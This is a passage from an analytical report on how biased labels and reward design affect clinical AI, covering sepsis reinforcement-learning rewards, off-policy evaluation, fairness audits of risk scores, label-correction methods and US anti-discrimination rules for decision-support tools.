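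In a 2019 critique, Jeter and colleagues objected, among other things, that four-hour windows are too coarse to capture rapid changes in a patient's condition, according to Sun and Tang. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and recovers within one window, the data may not show whether the drug was given before or after the collapse. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They gave further details of their methods and said that their framework differed from earlier work and had to bridge two very different research communities.

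The objection has some support. In one of Sun and Tang's two set-ups, policies trained on one-hour or two-hour windows were the most stable and performed best overall, though the differences were small. Nearly all earlier sepsis studies used four-hour windows.

### Why survival alone is a weak signal

With one treatment decision every four hours, three days of care contain 18 decisions. If the only reward comes at the end, the system has to infer which of them affected the outcome. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) point out in *MEDR* that a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very ill one may die despite the best treatment, so a system can learn false links between treatments and outcomes.

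Luck averages out only over a large number of patients. Suppose that 13 per cent of patients die, as in Raghu's data, and that choosing one dose over another changes the risk by one percentage point. The difference would reach twice its standard error only with about 9,000 similar patients on each dose. Raghu's whole dataset has 17,898 patients, spread over 25 actions and every degree of illness. If a minority group makes up a tenth of them, then even if its members were split evenly between just two doses, only differences of more than about three points would reach that threshold.

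Developers also have to decide which deaths to count. If they count all deaths within 90 days, good intensive care can look worse in a group with poor aftercare. Xu and colleagues count deaths only up to discharge from intensive care, because they argue that a system should be judged only on what it can control. But under that rule, a patient who leaves intensive care and then dies on a ward counts as a survivor.

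### What organ scores and vital signs can teach

To give the system more feedback, Raghu and colleagues added a reward for each window:

reward = −0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate).

Lactate builds up when tissues lack oxygen. Because the tanh function levels off, a change in lactate can raise or lower the reward by no more than 2. The reward also falls by 0.025 if SOFA stays the same and is above zero. The final reward is +15 if the patient survives and −15 if the patient dies.

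If lactate is in the usual units, a fall of 1 adds 1.5 to the reward, as much as a 12-point improvement in SOFA. The formula also rewards a sudden rise in lactate followed by a gradual fall. A rise of 4 subtracts 2.0, but a fall of 1 in each of the next four windows adds 6.1 in total. Lactate is then back where it started, and the system has gained 4.1, more than a quarter of the reward for saving a life. Fluids and vasopressors may not be able to produce this pattern at will, but nothing in the reward discourages it.

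Rewards based on vital signs can encourage treatment that doesn't address the underlying illness. Xu and colleagues give the example of a reward of 1 whenever mean blood pressure is between 70 and 80, which would favor drugs that raise blood pressure directly. Blood pressure can stay in that range while the infection gets worse and the drugs cause harm of their own.

A reward can even be higher for an early death than for survival. One comparison in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward based on NEWS2, a warning score from 0 to 20 calculated from vital signs. The reward is −NEWS2/20 in each window except the last, where it is −1 if the patient dies and 0 if the patient survives. Without the slight discounting, a patient who stays at a score of 8 for three days and survives receives −0.4 in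 each of the 17 windows before the last, or −6.8 in total. A patient with the same score who dies in the third window receives −1.8, which is the higher total.

SOFA's error for people with long-standing kidney disease mattered in triage but probably matters less here. A system that chooses doses compares treatments for the same patient, and SOFA points that no treatment can remove count equally against every treatment.

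### Rewards written by language models

Xu and colleagues had language models write the reward. Their method, medR, works in three steps:

1. A language model picks seven measurements that matter for the disease, such as lactate and urine output.
2. It writes 20 candidate reward functions. Each scores the patient's condition, pays for improvement in that score, and charges for each dose.
3. The researchers choose the candidate that best balances three tests: whether its rewards go with survival and stable organ function, whether they rely on recent measurements, and whether they go with improvement at low doses.

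If Φ is the score for the patient's condition, the reward is

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) − λ × (cost of the dose),

where λ sets how much doses count. This form closes the lactate loophole, because a rise in Φ and an equal fall cancel out, apart from the discounting. Deaths help to select the reward function but do not appear in it.

The researchers compared medR with standard rewards on three tasks: fluids and vasopressors for 7,501 sepsis patients, ventilator settings for 2,168 patients, and dialysis doses for 857. Higher returns, meaning those closer to zero, are better:

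| Reward used in training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (doctors' recorded care) | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Death or survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Changes in the patient's condition | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Both | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| medR, using GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

The survival reward produced the worst learned policy for sepsis and for ventilation. For dialysis, it performed almost the same as medR, and both had confidence intervals from about −50 to −17. Xu and colleagues conclude that survival should be used to check a reward, not as the reward itself.

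The scoring method makes the table less convincing. The returns are scores from a single reward, not survival rates, and that reward was written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, which the researchers had not used in training. If it also gives credit for stable measurements and low doses, medR will score higher, and a policy that gives more drugs to save more lives will score lower. The doctors also scored below every learned policy, which may mean only that they were pursuing other goals. The gap between medR and the survival reward was much smaller on a measure that doesn't depend on this reward. For sepsis patients who survived, agreement with doctors' decisions was 27.7 per cent for medR and 25.4 per cent for the survival reward.

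Sample functions in the paper show how such rewards could fail particular patients. According to the comments in the dialysis function, normal creatinine is between 0.1 and 0.2 on its scale. But the function gives the highest score at 0.21, the median for patients in the data, and only about half that score at 0.15. It therefore sets past patients' typical condition as the goal, and the score would fall if a patient's creatinine returned to normal.

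The sepsis function gives an improvement after 48 hours half the reward it gives the same improvement at the start, while the penalty for a dose stays the same. This discourages needlessly long stays, but it also makes treatment look less worthwhile for patients who recover slowly. medR's general formula also gives smaller rewards for improvements in out-of-date measurements. If a group of patients got fewer blood tests, the same recovery would produce smaller rewards, and the system would have less incentive to treat them.

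### Rewards learned from discharge summaries

Tan and colleagues derived the reward from doctors' discharge summaries, using a language model to score each sepsis patient's stay from 1 to 5. A 1 meant an abrupt death that might have been preventable, a 2 meant a death after a long or irreversible decline, and 3 to 5 meant survival with increasingly good recovery. Three clinicians also scored 150 of the summaries, and the model's scores agreed with theirs about as well as theirs agreed with each other (weighted kappa 0.91 and 0.92, respectively, where 1 is perfect agreement).

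The researchers then trained a network to give a reward for each state and action, so that stays with higher scores would have higher total rewards. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for two stays, the modelled probability that the first is better is

exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)].

Pairs with a bigger gap in scores received more weight, as did summaries that described the sepsis treatment clearly. The final data covered 25,370 intensive care stays. The team used the same algorithm to train four policies, one with the learned reward and one with each of three standard rewards, so only the reward differed.

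They did not estimate returns, because each policy had its own reward. They measured how far each patient's actual treatment was from what a policy recommended, and whether patients further from it did worse, adjusting for age, severity and other illnesses. The table shows the difference associated with being one standard deviation further away:

| Reward | Odds of death | Days free of organ support in first week | Hours until shock resolved |
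|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | × 1.62 | −0.84 | +7.8 |
| Death or survival only | × 1.65 | −0.62 | +5.1 |
| SOFA and lactate | × 1.65 | −0.64 | +5.4 |
| NEWS2 | × 1.36 | −0.49 | +6.5 |
| None (random doses) | × 0.99 | +0.21 | −4.2 |

The new reward did about as well as the survival reward on deaths and better on recovery. The pattern was similar in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, though most effects were smaller.

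Some of the advantage on recovery comes from how the reward and outcomes were defined. The language model's instructions told it to consider where patients went after discharge and whether they still needed dialysis or a ventilator, and the researchers then used discharge destination and organ support as outcomes. The count of days free of organ support also excludes any time on vasopressors. The policy recommends little treatment for less ill patients, so if one of them received a lot of vasopressor, their treatment differed greatly from the policy's recommendation and they had fewer support-free days by definition.

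The last row of the table compares patients' treatment with random doses, which contain no medical knowledge. Patients whose treatment was further from these doses still came out of shock 4.2 hours sooner. These patients probably needed few drugs in the first place. If so, the method partly measures how ill patients were, despite the adjustments.

Discharge summaries can also carry doctors' judgements about which patients are worth trying to save. The instructions list frailty, metastatic cancer and kidney failure as signs that a death was inevitable, and an inevitable death scores higher than an abrupt one. If doctors are quicker to call decline inevitable in disabled or older patients, those patients' deaths will score higher. Discharge home counts as a sign of good recovery, but it can also depend on whether a patient has family to help or insurance that pays for rehabilitation. Tan and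 colleagues acknowledge that the reward may inherit biases from the notes or the language model. Neither they nor Xu and colleagues report results by sex or race.

### How unequal care affects learning and evaluation

The rural patients who always received treatment late are the simplest case. Their records contain no examples of prompt care, so a system cannot learn its value from them, whatever the reward. More often, the records contain a few examples. If doctors gave a full dose to only 5 per cent of a group, a method that excludes actions with a probability below 10 per cent would never recommend that dose for the group, provided the state includes enough information to identify it.

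Off-policy evaluation makes the problem worse. Suppose a policy would give early vasopressors in each of three time windows. In each window, doctors gave them 80 per cent of the time in one group of 1,000 patients and 20 per cent of the time in a second group of 1,000 with the same illness.

About 512 patients in the first group match the policy in all three windows, each with a weight of about 2. Only about eight match in the second group, each with a weight of 125. One more death among those eight would raise the second group's estimated mortality by 12.5 percentage points. The effective sample size is 512 for the first group alone, and adding the second group reduces it to about 32 even though the number of patients doubles.

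A developer who requires a large effective sample size, as Sun and Tang sensibly did, would therefore tend to reject this policy. A policy that kept withholding early vasopressors from the second group would pass more easily because it resembles what the doctors did.

Unrecorded reasons for treatment can also mislead the system. Suppose doctors give vasopressors to men as soon as their blood pressure falls, but to women only when they look close to death. The record contains the blood pressure but not how the patient looked. Among women with identical records, those given the drug would be sicker and die more often, so the system would learn that vasopressors harm women. If the state omitted sex, these cases would also distort the estimates for men.

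*Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference* (Jeong, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to look for differences in care between patient groups. Researchers train a model to imitate how doctors treat one group, then apply it to the records of another. If a model trained on men's care predicts higher vasopressor doses for women than they got, women received less than men with similar readings. Imitation models trained on 9,306 intensive care stays predicted doctors' choice of dose fairly well (AUC 0.83).

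Jeong and colleagues left the numerical comparison between groups to future work. Their evidence so far is a set of plots of treatment over time. Women generally received less vasopressor than men, fluids were similar until late in treatment, and the patterns differed between racial groups. The plots do not adjust for how ill the patients were, so they can't show that anyone was undertreated. Jeong and colleagues also cite earlier research in which severely ill women were less likely than men to receive life support such as mechanical ventilation.

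Researchers have measured some differences in past care, but the claim that a learned sepsis policy would harm a particular group is still an inference from how the methods work. They tested the policies described here only on old records, so no patient received worse treatment because of them.

### When to start vasopressin

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied when to add vasopressin to a patient's treatment, a narrower question than the AI Clinician's developers asked. Patients in septic shock usually get norepinephrine first, and doctors disagree about when to add the second drug. In the study, known as OVISS, the researchers learned a rule for this decision from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals. The reward combined death in hospital with changes in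 lactate, blood pressure, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose.

The rule would have given vasopressin to 87 per cent of the patients in the outside hospitals, but doctors gave it to 31 per cent. It would also have started the drug slightly earlier (a median of four hours into shock instead of five), when patients were receiving about half as much norepinephrine. When doctors' decisions matched the rule, the odds of death were 19 per cent lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

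The reward may have pushed the rule towards vasopressin. The drug raises blood pressure and lets doctors reduce norepinephrine, so giving it can increase the reward before anyone knows whether the patient will live. The comparison of deaths is better evidence because it does not depend on the weights in the reward. The researchers also repeated the analysis with equal weights.

But the comparison is still observational, and the data did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors had brought it under control. The team checked for hidden differences between patients in several ways. One test was whether the rule appeared to affect whether death fell in an odd or even time block, which it could not plausibly change. Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis had found no significant reduction in deaths, according to *OVISS*, The Bottom Line's review of the study. Those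 trials did not test this rule, but they are a reason to doubt an effect this large.

Critical care doctors have been cautious too. Natalie Achamallah said in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, which cites a separate observational study from 2025, argues that the severity of shock will affect outcomes more than arbitrary time limits.

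Unlike the medR and discharge summary studies, OVISS was designed to evaluate its rule separately by sex, race and age. The outside hospitals had 1,064 Black patients, about a tenth of the total. Asian, Hispanic and Native American patients were grouped with people of unknown race, and this category made up 45 per cent of the patients used to derive the rule. These racial categories limit the analysis, because a result for such a mixed group could hide opposite effects within it.

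Differences in practice between hospitals further complicate the comparison. Doctors in the Pittsburgh system typically started vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.6 micrograms per kilogram per minute, while those in California typically started it at 0.14. If Black and White patients tend to go to different hospitals, an apparent difference in how well the rule suits them could be due to where they were treated. The researchers added hospital characteristics to one of their checks, which partly addresses this problem.

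### From records to trials

HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the OVISS researchers plan to use the model in real clinical settings before expanding nationally. Tan and colleagues want policies like theirs to run silently alongside doctors before they guide care.

A trial would also have to measure what doctors do with the advice. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* points out that recommendations matter only if clinicians act on them. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examines subtler ways advice can affect treatment. If doctors followed recommendations for some groups of patients and overruled them for others, a fair policy could still lead to unequal care.

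A trial would also need to be large. About 41 per cent of patients in the outside hospitals died. If following the rule really reduced the odds of death by 19 per cent, a trial that randomised individual patients would need about 3,000 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the benefit. Only about 300 would be Black if the trial enrolled the same mix of patients as OVISS. Detecting the same benefit in Black patients alone would require about 30,000 participants with that mix, or fewer if the trial deliberately recruited more Black patients.

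## Detecting and correcting a biased label

A calibration check cannot detect a biased label, because it uses that label as the outcome. Accuracy and error rates have the same weakness.

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 patients each include 200 ill people, but the records show 180 of the cases in the first group and only 120 in the second. A model that reproduced these records would appear perfect in both groups, although it would miss 20 ill people in the first and 80 in the second. A model that identified all 400 ill people would appear worse because it would seem to raise 20 false alarms in the first group and 80 in the second. Someone checking the model for fairness might conclude that it overdiagnoses the second group.

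Correcting a gap measured on the wrong label can also do harm. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) showed this in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, using the 48,784 patient-years of synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They trained a model to predict spending without using race. At the 55th percentile of its scores, White patients cost more than Black patients, the reverse of what the commercial algorithm had shown. A developer who took this for unfairness might add race to the model. When the researchers did so, spending at that percentile became equal. But Black patients already had more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score, and adding race widened that gap.

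### An audit in four steps

The 2019 study of the cost algorithm suggests a procedure that other hospitals can follow. For the hospital with 4,000 heart failure patients and 200 home-monitoring places, an audit of possible bias against poorer patients could go like this:

1. **Name the intended quantity.** The managers write down that the places are for the patients with the most severe heart failure. The model's target, emergency admission within a year, is only a proxy for that.
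2. **Find a second measure of it.** This should reach the records by a different route from the target, so that the same barrier to care does not distort both. The hospital might use a walking test, which records how far a patient can walk in six minutes. Staff should do the test before anyone gets a place, because monitoring could change the result.
3. **Compare groups at equal scores.** Analysts sort patients into bands by score and compare the average walking distance of poorer and richer patients in each band. If poorer patients walk less far than richer patients with the same score, the model probably understates how ill they are.
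4. **Repeat the comparison at the capacity threshold.** An average over all 4,000 patients can hide a large gap near the top 5 per cent, where a small error in the score decides who gets a place.

The hospital may need to combine several years of data for the last step, because only 160 of the 4,000 patients are within two percentage points of the threshold. If 40 of them are poor and walking distances have a standard deviation of 100 metres, the difference in mean distance between poor and other patients has a standard error of about 18 metres. The hospital could not reliably distinguish a gap of less than about 36 metres from chance.

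If the places are for the patients who would benefit most, the second measure has to be an estimate of the effect of monitoring, preferably from a randomised trial, rather than a walking test.

### When a second measure is good enough

A second measure can be as biased as the first. Mhasawade and colleagues used causal diagrams, which show how some quantities influence others, to work out what an auditor can conclude from a second measure. They found that this depends on whether that measure is a cause or an effect of the intended quantity.

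The second measure can be an effect of the intended quantity, as walking distance is an effect of heart failure. Walking distance is unbiased if equally ill patients get similar results whatever their group. The second measure can also be a cause. If the intended quantity is heart attacks over the next year, an auditor might use the narrowing of patients' arteries today. This measure is unbiased if patients with the same narrowing have the same risk of a heart attack in every group, which would not be true if one group got worse preventive treatment.

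| Unbiased second measure | If groups differ on it at equal scores | If groups match on it at equal scores |
|---|---|---|
| An effect of the intended quantity | The groups also differ on the intended quantity | Inconclusive, because the measure may be too rough to show a difference |
| A cause of the intended quantity | Inconclusive, because the difference may not carry through | The groups also match on the intended quantity |

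The first row assumes that walking distance depends only on illness and chance. Under that assumption, if poorer and richer patients with the same score walk different distances on average, they cannot be equally ill.

Finding no gap on a rough measure of illness does not show that two groups with the same score are equally ill, because a rough measure can hide a real gap. Suppose 40 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another are severely ill at the same score. A test that is positive in 90 per cent of severely ill people and 10 per cent of others would show a gap of 8 percentage points. A test that is positive in 60 per cent of severely ill people and 40 per cent of others would show a gap of only 2 points, which a small audit could easily miss.

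In one simulation of 10,000 artificial cases by Mhasawade and colleagues, a model trained on a biased label passed the fairness check on that label but failed it on the true outcome and on two unbiased measures. The failure was larger on the more precise of the two measures. Unless two errors happen to cancel, a model that treats groups equally on a biased measure treats them unequally on the quantity that measure is meant to capture.

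This method needs at least one unbiased measure. Identifying one requires knowing how the records were made, because the data alone aren't enough to tell which measures are unbiased. In their test on the insurance data, Mhasawade and colleagues assumed that the number of chronic conditions was unbiased, although access to care affects that number.

An imperfect measure can still be informative if the auditor knows which way it errs. Suppose doctors miss more illness in Black patients. If Black patients still have more diagnoses than other patients with the same score, the true gap in illness is even larger. But equal counts would not show that the groups are equally ill, because Black patients might have more undiagnosed illness.

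### Why unequal error rates can mislead

Many fairness audits compare how often a model misses cases in each group. Pfohl and colleagues show that these rates can differ even when the model and its labels are both right.

Suppose a well-calibrated model gives every patient a risk of either 10 or 40 per cent, and a hospital treats every patient whose risk is 40 per cent. Of 100 older patients, 80 have a risk of 40 per cent and 20 have a risk of 10 per cent. On average, 34 of them fall ill, and the hospital treats 32 of those 34, or 94 per cent. Of 100 younger patients, 20 have a risk of 40 per cent and 80 have a risk of 10 per cent. On average, 16 of them fall ill, and the hospital treats only eight of those 16, or 50 per cent.

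A score of 40 per cent corresponds to the same risk in both age groups, and the error rates differ only because more of the older patients are at high risk. An audit of missed cases would nevertheless report a serious bias against younger patients, while an audit of unnecessary treatment would report one against older patients, because the hospital treats 73 per cent of the older patients who stay well and 14 per cent of the younger ones.

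Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend a controlled comparison alongside the usual one. The auditor reweights the whole population so that its mix of scores matches that of one group, then compares the two. If the whole population in this example had the younger patients' mix of scores, the hospital would treat 50 per cent of cases in that population, as it does among younger patients, and the apparent bias would disappear. Any remaining gap would show that the scores mean different things in different groups.

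An auditor can also match patients on their characteristics instead of their scores. For a model that does not use group membership, matching this way removes the difference between groups only if those characteristics are related to illness in the same way in every group. That condition would fail if, for example, heart attacks caused different symptoms in women and men.

The comparison has limits of its own:

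- It assumes correct labels. To look for label bias, the auditor has to replace the label with the second measure.
- A poor model can pass. If a model gives everyone the same score, and the groups have the same average risk, its scores mean the same thing in both groups but are useless for choosing patients.
- Missing patients can distort it. Suppose the hospital has walking tests only for people who attended a clinic. An accurate model still holds up if attendance depends only on characteristics it uses, such as age. It may not if attendance also depends on how ill people are.

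### Comparing candidate labels with AEquity

Some developers have several possible labels and no trusted measure to check them against. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) presents AEquity, a method that estimates how hard it is for a neural network to learn the patterns in each group's data.

AEq is calculated with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each patient's data and then reconstructs it with some error. The researchers train the network on samples of different sizes from one group of patients with a given label, such as Black patients with high costs. They plot the reconstruction error against the sample size and estimate from the curve's bend how many patients the network needs. AEq is the base-2 logarithm of that number, so a difference of 1 between two groups means that the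 network needs twice as many patients from one as from the other.

The reasoning is that a label with the same meaning in both groups should mark similar patients as high-risk, so their AEq values should be close. AEquity therefore recommends the label with the smallest difference between the groups' AEq values.

Gulamali and colleagues tested this on the three labels that Obermeyer and colleagues compared, using 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half White. Among patients at high risk by total cost, the AEq values of Black and White patients differed by 0.47 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52), so one group needed about 39 per cent more patients than the other. The difference was also significant for avoidable cost, but not for active chronic conditions (interval −0.04 to 0.16). In the low-risk group, the difference was significant for all three labels, but again smallest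 for chronic conditions.

AEquity therefore selected the label favoured in the 2019 study from a small sample, so it can give an early warning with little data. But it measures how complex the patients' data are, not how ill the patients are. If every Black patient in the high-risk group had somewhat worse blood results than the White patients, but the results varied in the same way, the two groups' data could be equally easy to reconstruct. AEquity might then miss the bias in a label that selected only the sickest Black patients. It could also flag an unbiased label, because two groups of equally ill patients can have different mixtures of diseases.

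The team also applied AEquity to deaths in a US health survey of 47,261 people. The racial difference in AEq was 1.00 for death within one year and 0.60 for death within five years, although the paper's separate five-year values for the two groups, 7.0 and 6.6, differ by only 0.4. The researchers then trained one model on five-year deaths with extra data from Black participants, and another on one-year deaths with the survey's ordinary mix. The gap in AUC between the races was up to 80 per cent smaller in the first model. This is weak support for switching labels, because the two models predict different outcomes. A hospital that needs to know who will die within a year can't simply predict deaths over five years instead.

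For chest X-rays, the researchers used AEquity only to decide whose images to collect, because they had no better labels to compare with the existing ones. They acknowledge that AEquity can't show why a label is distorted, and that a developer who finds a distorted label still needs a better one.

### Choosing a new target

The most direct repair is to change the label. In the 2019 study, using an index of health and cost as the label removed 84 per cent of the excess illness among Black patients. The remaining difficulty is finding a label that is better for the people the old one ranked too low.

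Diagnoses are the usual candidate to replace spending as the label, but they also depend on access to care. Helen and Ruth, the two patients with identical illnesses, each have five chronic conditions. Ruth misses a fifth of the care she needs, so her spending is 80 per cent of Helen's. If the missed appointments also leave two of her conditions undiagnosed, her diagnosis count will be 60 per cent of Helen's and will understate her need more than her spending does.

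The 2019 results suggest that this did not happen to Black patients as a whole. They had more diagnoses than White patients with the same spending, so diagnoses probably understated their illness by less than spending did. The remaining error could still be large. If doctors had missed a fifth of Black patients' chronic conditions and none of White patients', Black patients would actually have had 98 per cent more conditions than White patients, not the recorded 58 per cent.

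Statistical corrections for missing tests can reduce this error when their assumptions hold. Another option is to measure need directly in a sample of the population. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, point out that such a sample can be useful even if it is too small to train a model. A hospital could examine a few hundred randomly chosen patients, including some who rarely attend, and use the results to choose between models trained on labels that are cheaper to collect.

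A new target also needs a new audit, using a measure that was not part of the target. A model trained to predict diagnoses will do well when auditors count diagnoses. For the heart failure patients, the hospital could train the model to predict test results and check it against the symptoms patients report.

### Training on patients' own reports

Patients' own reports sometimes measure the intended quantity better than the record does, and pain is the clearest case. *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, 2021) used patients' reports of pain to find what doctors' readings of knee X-rays missed.

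Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis on a scale that researchers developed decades ago in White British populations. Black patients tend to report more pain than White patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage that is visible on the X-ray but not reflected in the grade. A model trained to reproduce radiologists' grades could not distinguish these explanations, because it would miss any damage that the grades miss.

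Pierson and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict from the X-ray how much pain the patient reported. Black patients reported more pain, and the team measured how much of this racial gap disappeared when they compared patients with the same measured severity. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade removed 9 per cent of the gap (95 per cent confidence interval 3 to 16), and adjusting for the network's prediction removed 43 per cent. The results were similar for the gaps in pain associated with lower income and less education.

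This suggests that much of the unexplained pain comes from the knee. Doctors consider severity when deciding who should have a knee replacement, so a grade that leaves out damage can keep people from surgery. The racial and socioeconomic diversity of the training data was also important to the result. This is consistent with the finding that more data can't repair a biased label, because here the label had already changed.

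Neural networks can often infer a patient's race from an X-ray, so a network could account for part of a racial gap in pain simply by recognising race. Checking that the network also distinguishes more painful knees from less painful ones among Black patients alone helps guard against this.

Patients' reports have other weaknesses as labels. People with the same damage may describe their pain differently depending on their language and expectations, and someone who has had a disability for decades may report less distress than someone with a recent injury. If reports decided who got surgery, some patients would have a reason to exaggerate. Severe pain shows that a patient needs help but not that surgery would provide it, and the study did not test whether patients whom the network rated as severe would do better after an operation.

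### Adjusting the spending data before training

A payment formula has to forecast money, so its developers can't simply replace spending with a measure of illness or pain, but they can change the spending figures. Bergquist, Layton and colleagues (2019), in *Data transformations to improve the performance of health plan payment methods*, adjusted the data to show what insurers ought to spend, then fitted the formula in the usual way.

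They tried this on two problems in Medicare's payments to private insurers: insufficient care for people with chronic illnesses and unequal care between richer and poorer areas. A formula fitted to unadjusted spending would tend to prolong both.

Ruth received 80 per cent of the care she needed and cost $8,000, so her corrected cost is $8,000 / 0.8, or $10,000. But nobody observes the 80 per cent directly, and reasonable estimates can differ. In the 2019 study, the racial gap in spending was $1,801 when the researchers compared patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 when they compared patients with the same specific illnesses. Correcting Black patients' average spending of $8,442 would therefore raise it by 21 or 14 per cent, depending on which gap is added.

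A flat addition is also crude because it adds the same amount for a Black patient who has excellent care as for one who has almost none. An adjustment based on measures of access, such as missed appointments or distance from a specialist, would be more precise and would also help White patients with poor access. However, it would need data that insurance claims often lack.

Correcting the label may also change the ranking less than developers expect. Suppose race is not among the predictors and half the people with a certain medical record are Black. Adding $1,801 to the Black patients' costs raises the forecast by about $900 for everyone with that record, so Black and White patients with identical records still get identical scores. The correction raises Black patients' ranking only through characteristics that are more common among them, such as living in particular areas.

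The approach suits payments better than lists of patients. A higher payment gives an insurer more reason to enrol members of an under-served group, but does not make the insurer spend the money on their care. Bergquist and colleagues compared their method with two common alternatives and found that the alternatives' side effects varied with context, so a formula that corrects one misallocation may worsen another.

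### Removing predictors that track the label's error

Developers who can't change a biased label can still choose which facts about patients the model uses. Including more facts can make predictions of the intended quantity worse when the label is biased. Developers usually include everything available because extra information rarely makes predictions of the label itself worse.

Two people may have the same recorded diagnoses, but one lives near the hospital and the other lives far away. The patient who lives farther away has had fewer chances to get a diagnosis, so the same record may indicate more illness. But patients who live far away use less care and cost less. If a model that predicts spending includes distance, it lowers the score of the patient who is probably sicker.

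Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a condition for when adding a predictor does harm if the model is trained on a label, such as spending, that stands in for the intended quantity, such as need. If the forecast is linear in the new predictor, developers should leave it out when, among patients with the same values for the existing predictors, it rises with the label but falls with the intended quantity, or the reverse. They should also leave it out if it is related to the label but not to the intended quantity.

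The underlying result shows that an extra predictor can do harm in other cases too. Adding Z changes the average squared error in predicting Y by

V − 2C,

where V is the variance that Z adds to the forecasts of patients with the same X, and C is the average covariance between those forecasts and Y. When C is zero or negative, the error has to rise. When C is positive, the error still rises unless C is more than half of V.

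For example, suppose that half of the patients with a certain set of diagnoses live near the hospital and half live far away. Including distance adds $1,000 to the spending forecast for those nearby and subtracts $1,000 for the rest, so V is 1,000², or 1,000,000. If those nearby truly need $400 more care than average and the rest need $400 less, C is 1,000 × 400, or 400,000, and the squared error rises by 200,000. Including distance moves the forecasts in the right direction but so far that they predict need less accurately. It would help only if the true difference from the average were more than $500, half the $1,000 adjustment.

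#### The test on insurance data

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried this on the synthetic insurance data from the 2019 study. They trained two models to predict future cost, one using 150 predictors that covered patients' current health, demographics and past spending, and the other using only the 128 that described current health. They then counted how many of the patients that each model chose had at least three chronic diseases the following year.

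The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size tested and also selected more Black patients. Both models used the biased label, so a developer without a better label could have improved the programme just by removing 22 predictors.

Part of this advantage may come from how it was measured. A model that uses only current health should be good at finding people who will have several diagnoses next year, since most chronic diseases persist. Any illness that doctors had not diagnosed would be missing from both the predictors and the test. The researchers also removed all 22 predictors together, so the comparison can't show which removals helped. Removing past spending seems likely to have helped, but the set also included age, which a model may well need to estimate how ill someone is.

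To apply the condition, developers need to know how a predictor is related to the intended quantity, which they usually can't observe. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest simulating that quantity under a range of assumptions, and did so with 25,918 felony cases, where arrest was the label and offending was the intended quantity. The model without neighbourhood data was better whenever they assumed that people from heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than people elsewhere with the same age and arrest record. A hospital could do the same with distance or past spending, and remove the predictor only if the smaller model did better under most of the assumptions its doctors found plausible.

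Deleting race from the predictors would not serve the same purpose, because race may be related to need in the same direction as it is to the label. The choice of predictors should depend on whether each one carries information about illness or about the error in the record.

### Who has to look for these errors

In the US, the most specific duty comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal funds. A regulation in the Federal Register (2024) applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in its guide, *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, that the definition includes tools without software, such as triage flowcharts. The regulation could therefore cover a points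 system like SOFA as well as machine learning.

The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections and Advance Health Care* explains that organisations under the regulation must take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination when they use such tools. The duty to look for discrimination applies to tools whose inputs measure a protected characteristic, but label bias comes from the target the tool predicts. A spending score with no such input would fall outside that duty, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply to its use. Most clinical scores use age or sex, so hospitals have to check them. A hospital that examined only how a score used age and sex could still overlook a label that understated illness in Black or poorer patients.

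Most of the regulation has survived a legal challenge. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions and confirms that the unlisted ones remain in force. The provision on decision support tools is not on the list.

Enforcement against racial discrimination may still become harder. In July 2026 the health department announced the end of "disparate-impact liability" under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes (HHS, 2026). Those regulations had covered conduct that was discriminatory in effect as well as in purpose, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. The department issued the change without notice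 and comment, and it took effect immediately.

Bias in a label is usually unintended. The developers of the cost algorithm, for example, had deliberately left race out. Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so a hospital accused of using a biased score might now argue that nobody intended the result. It is unclear whether that defence would succeed under the provision on decision support tools.

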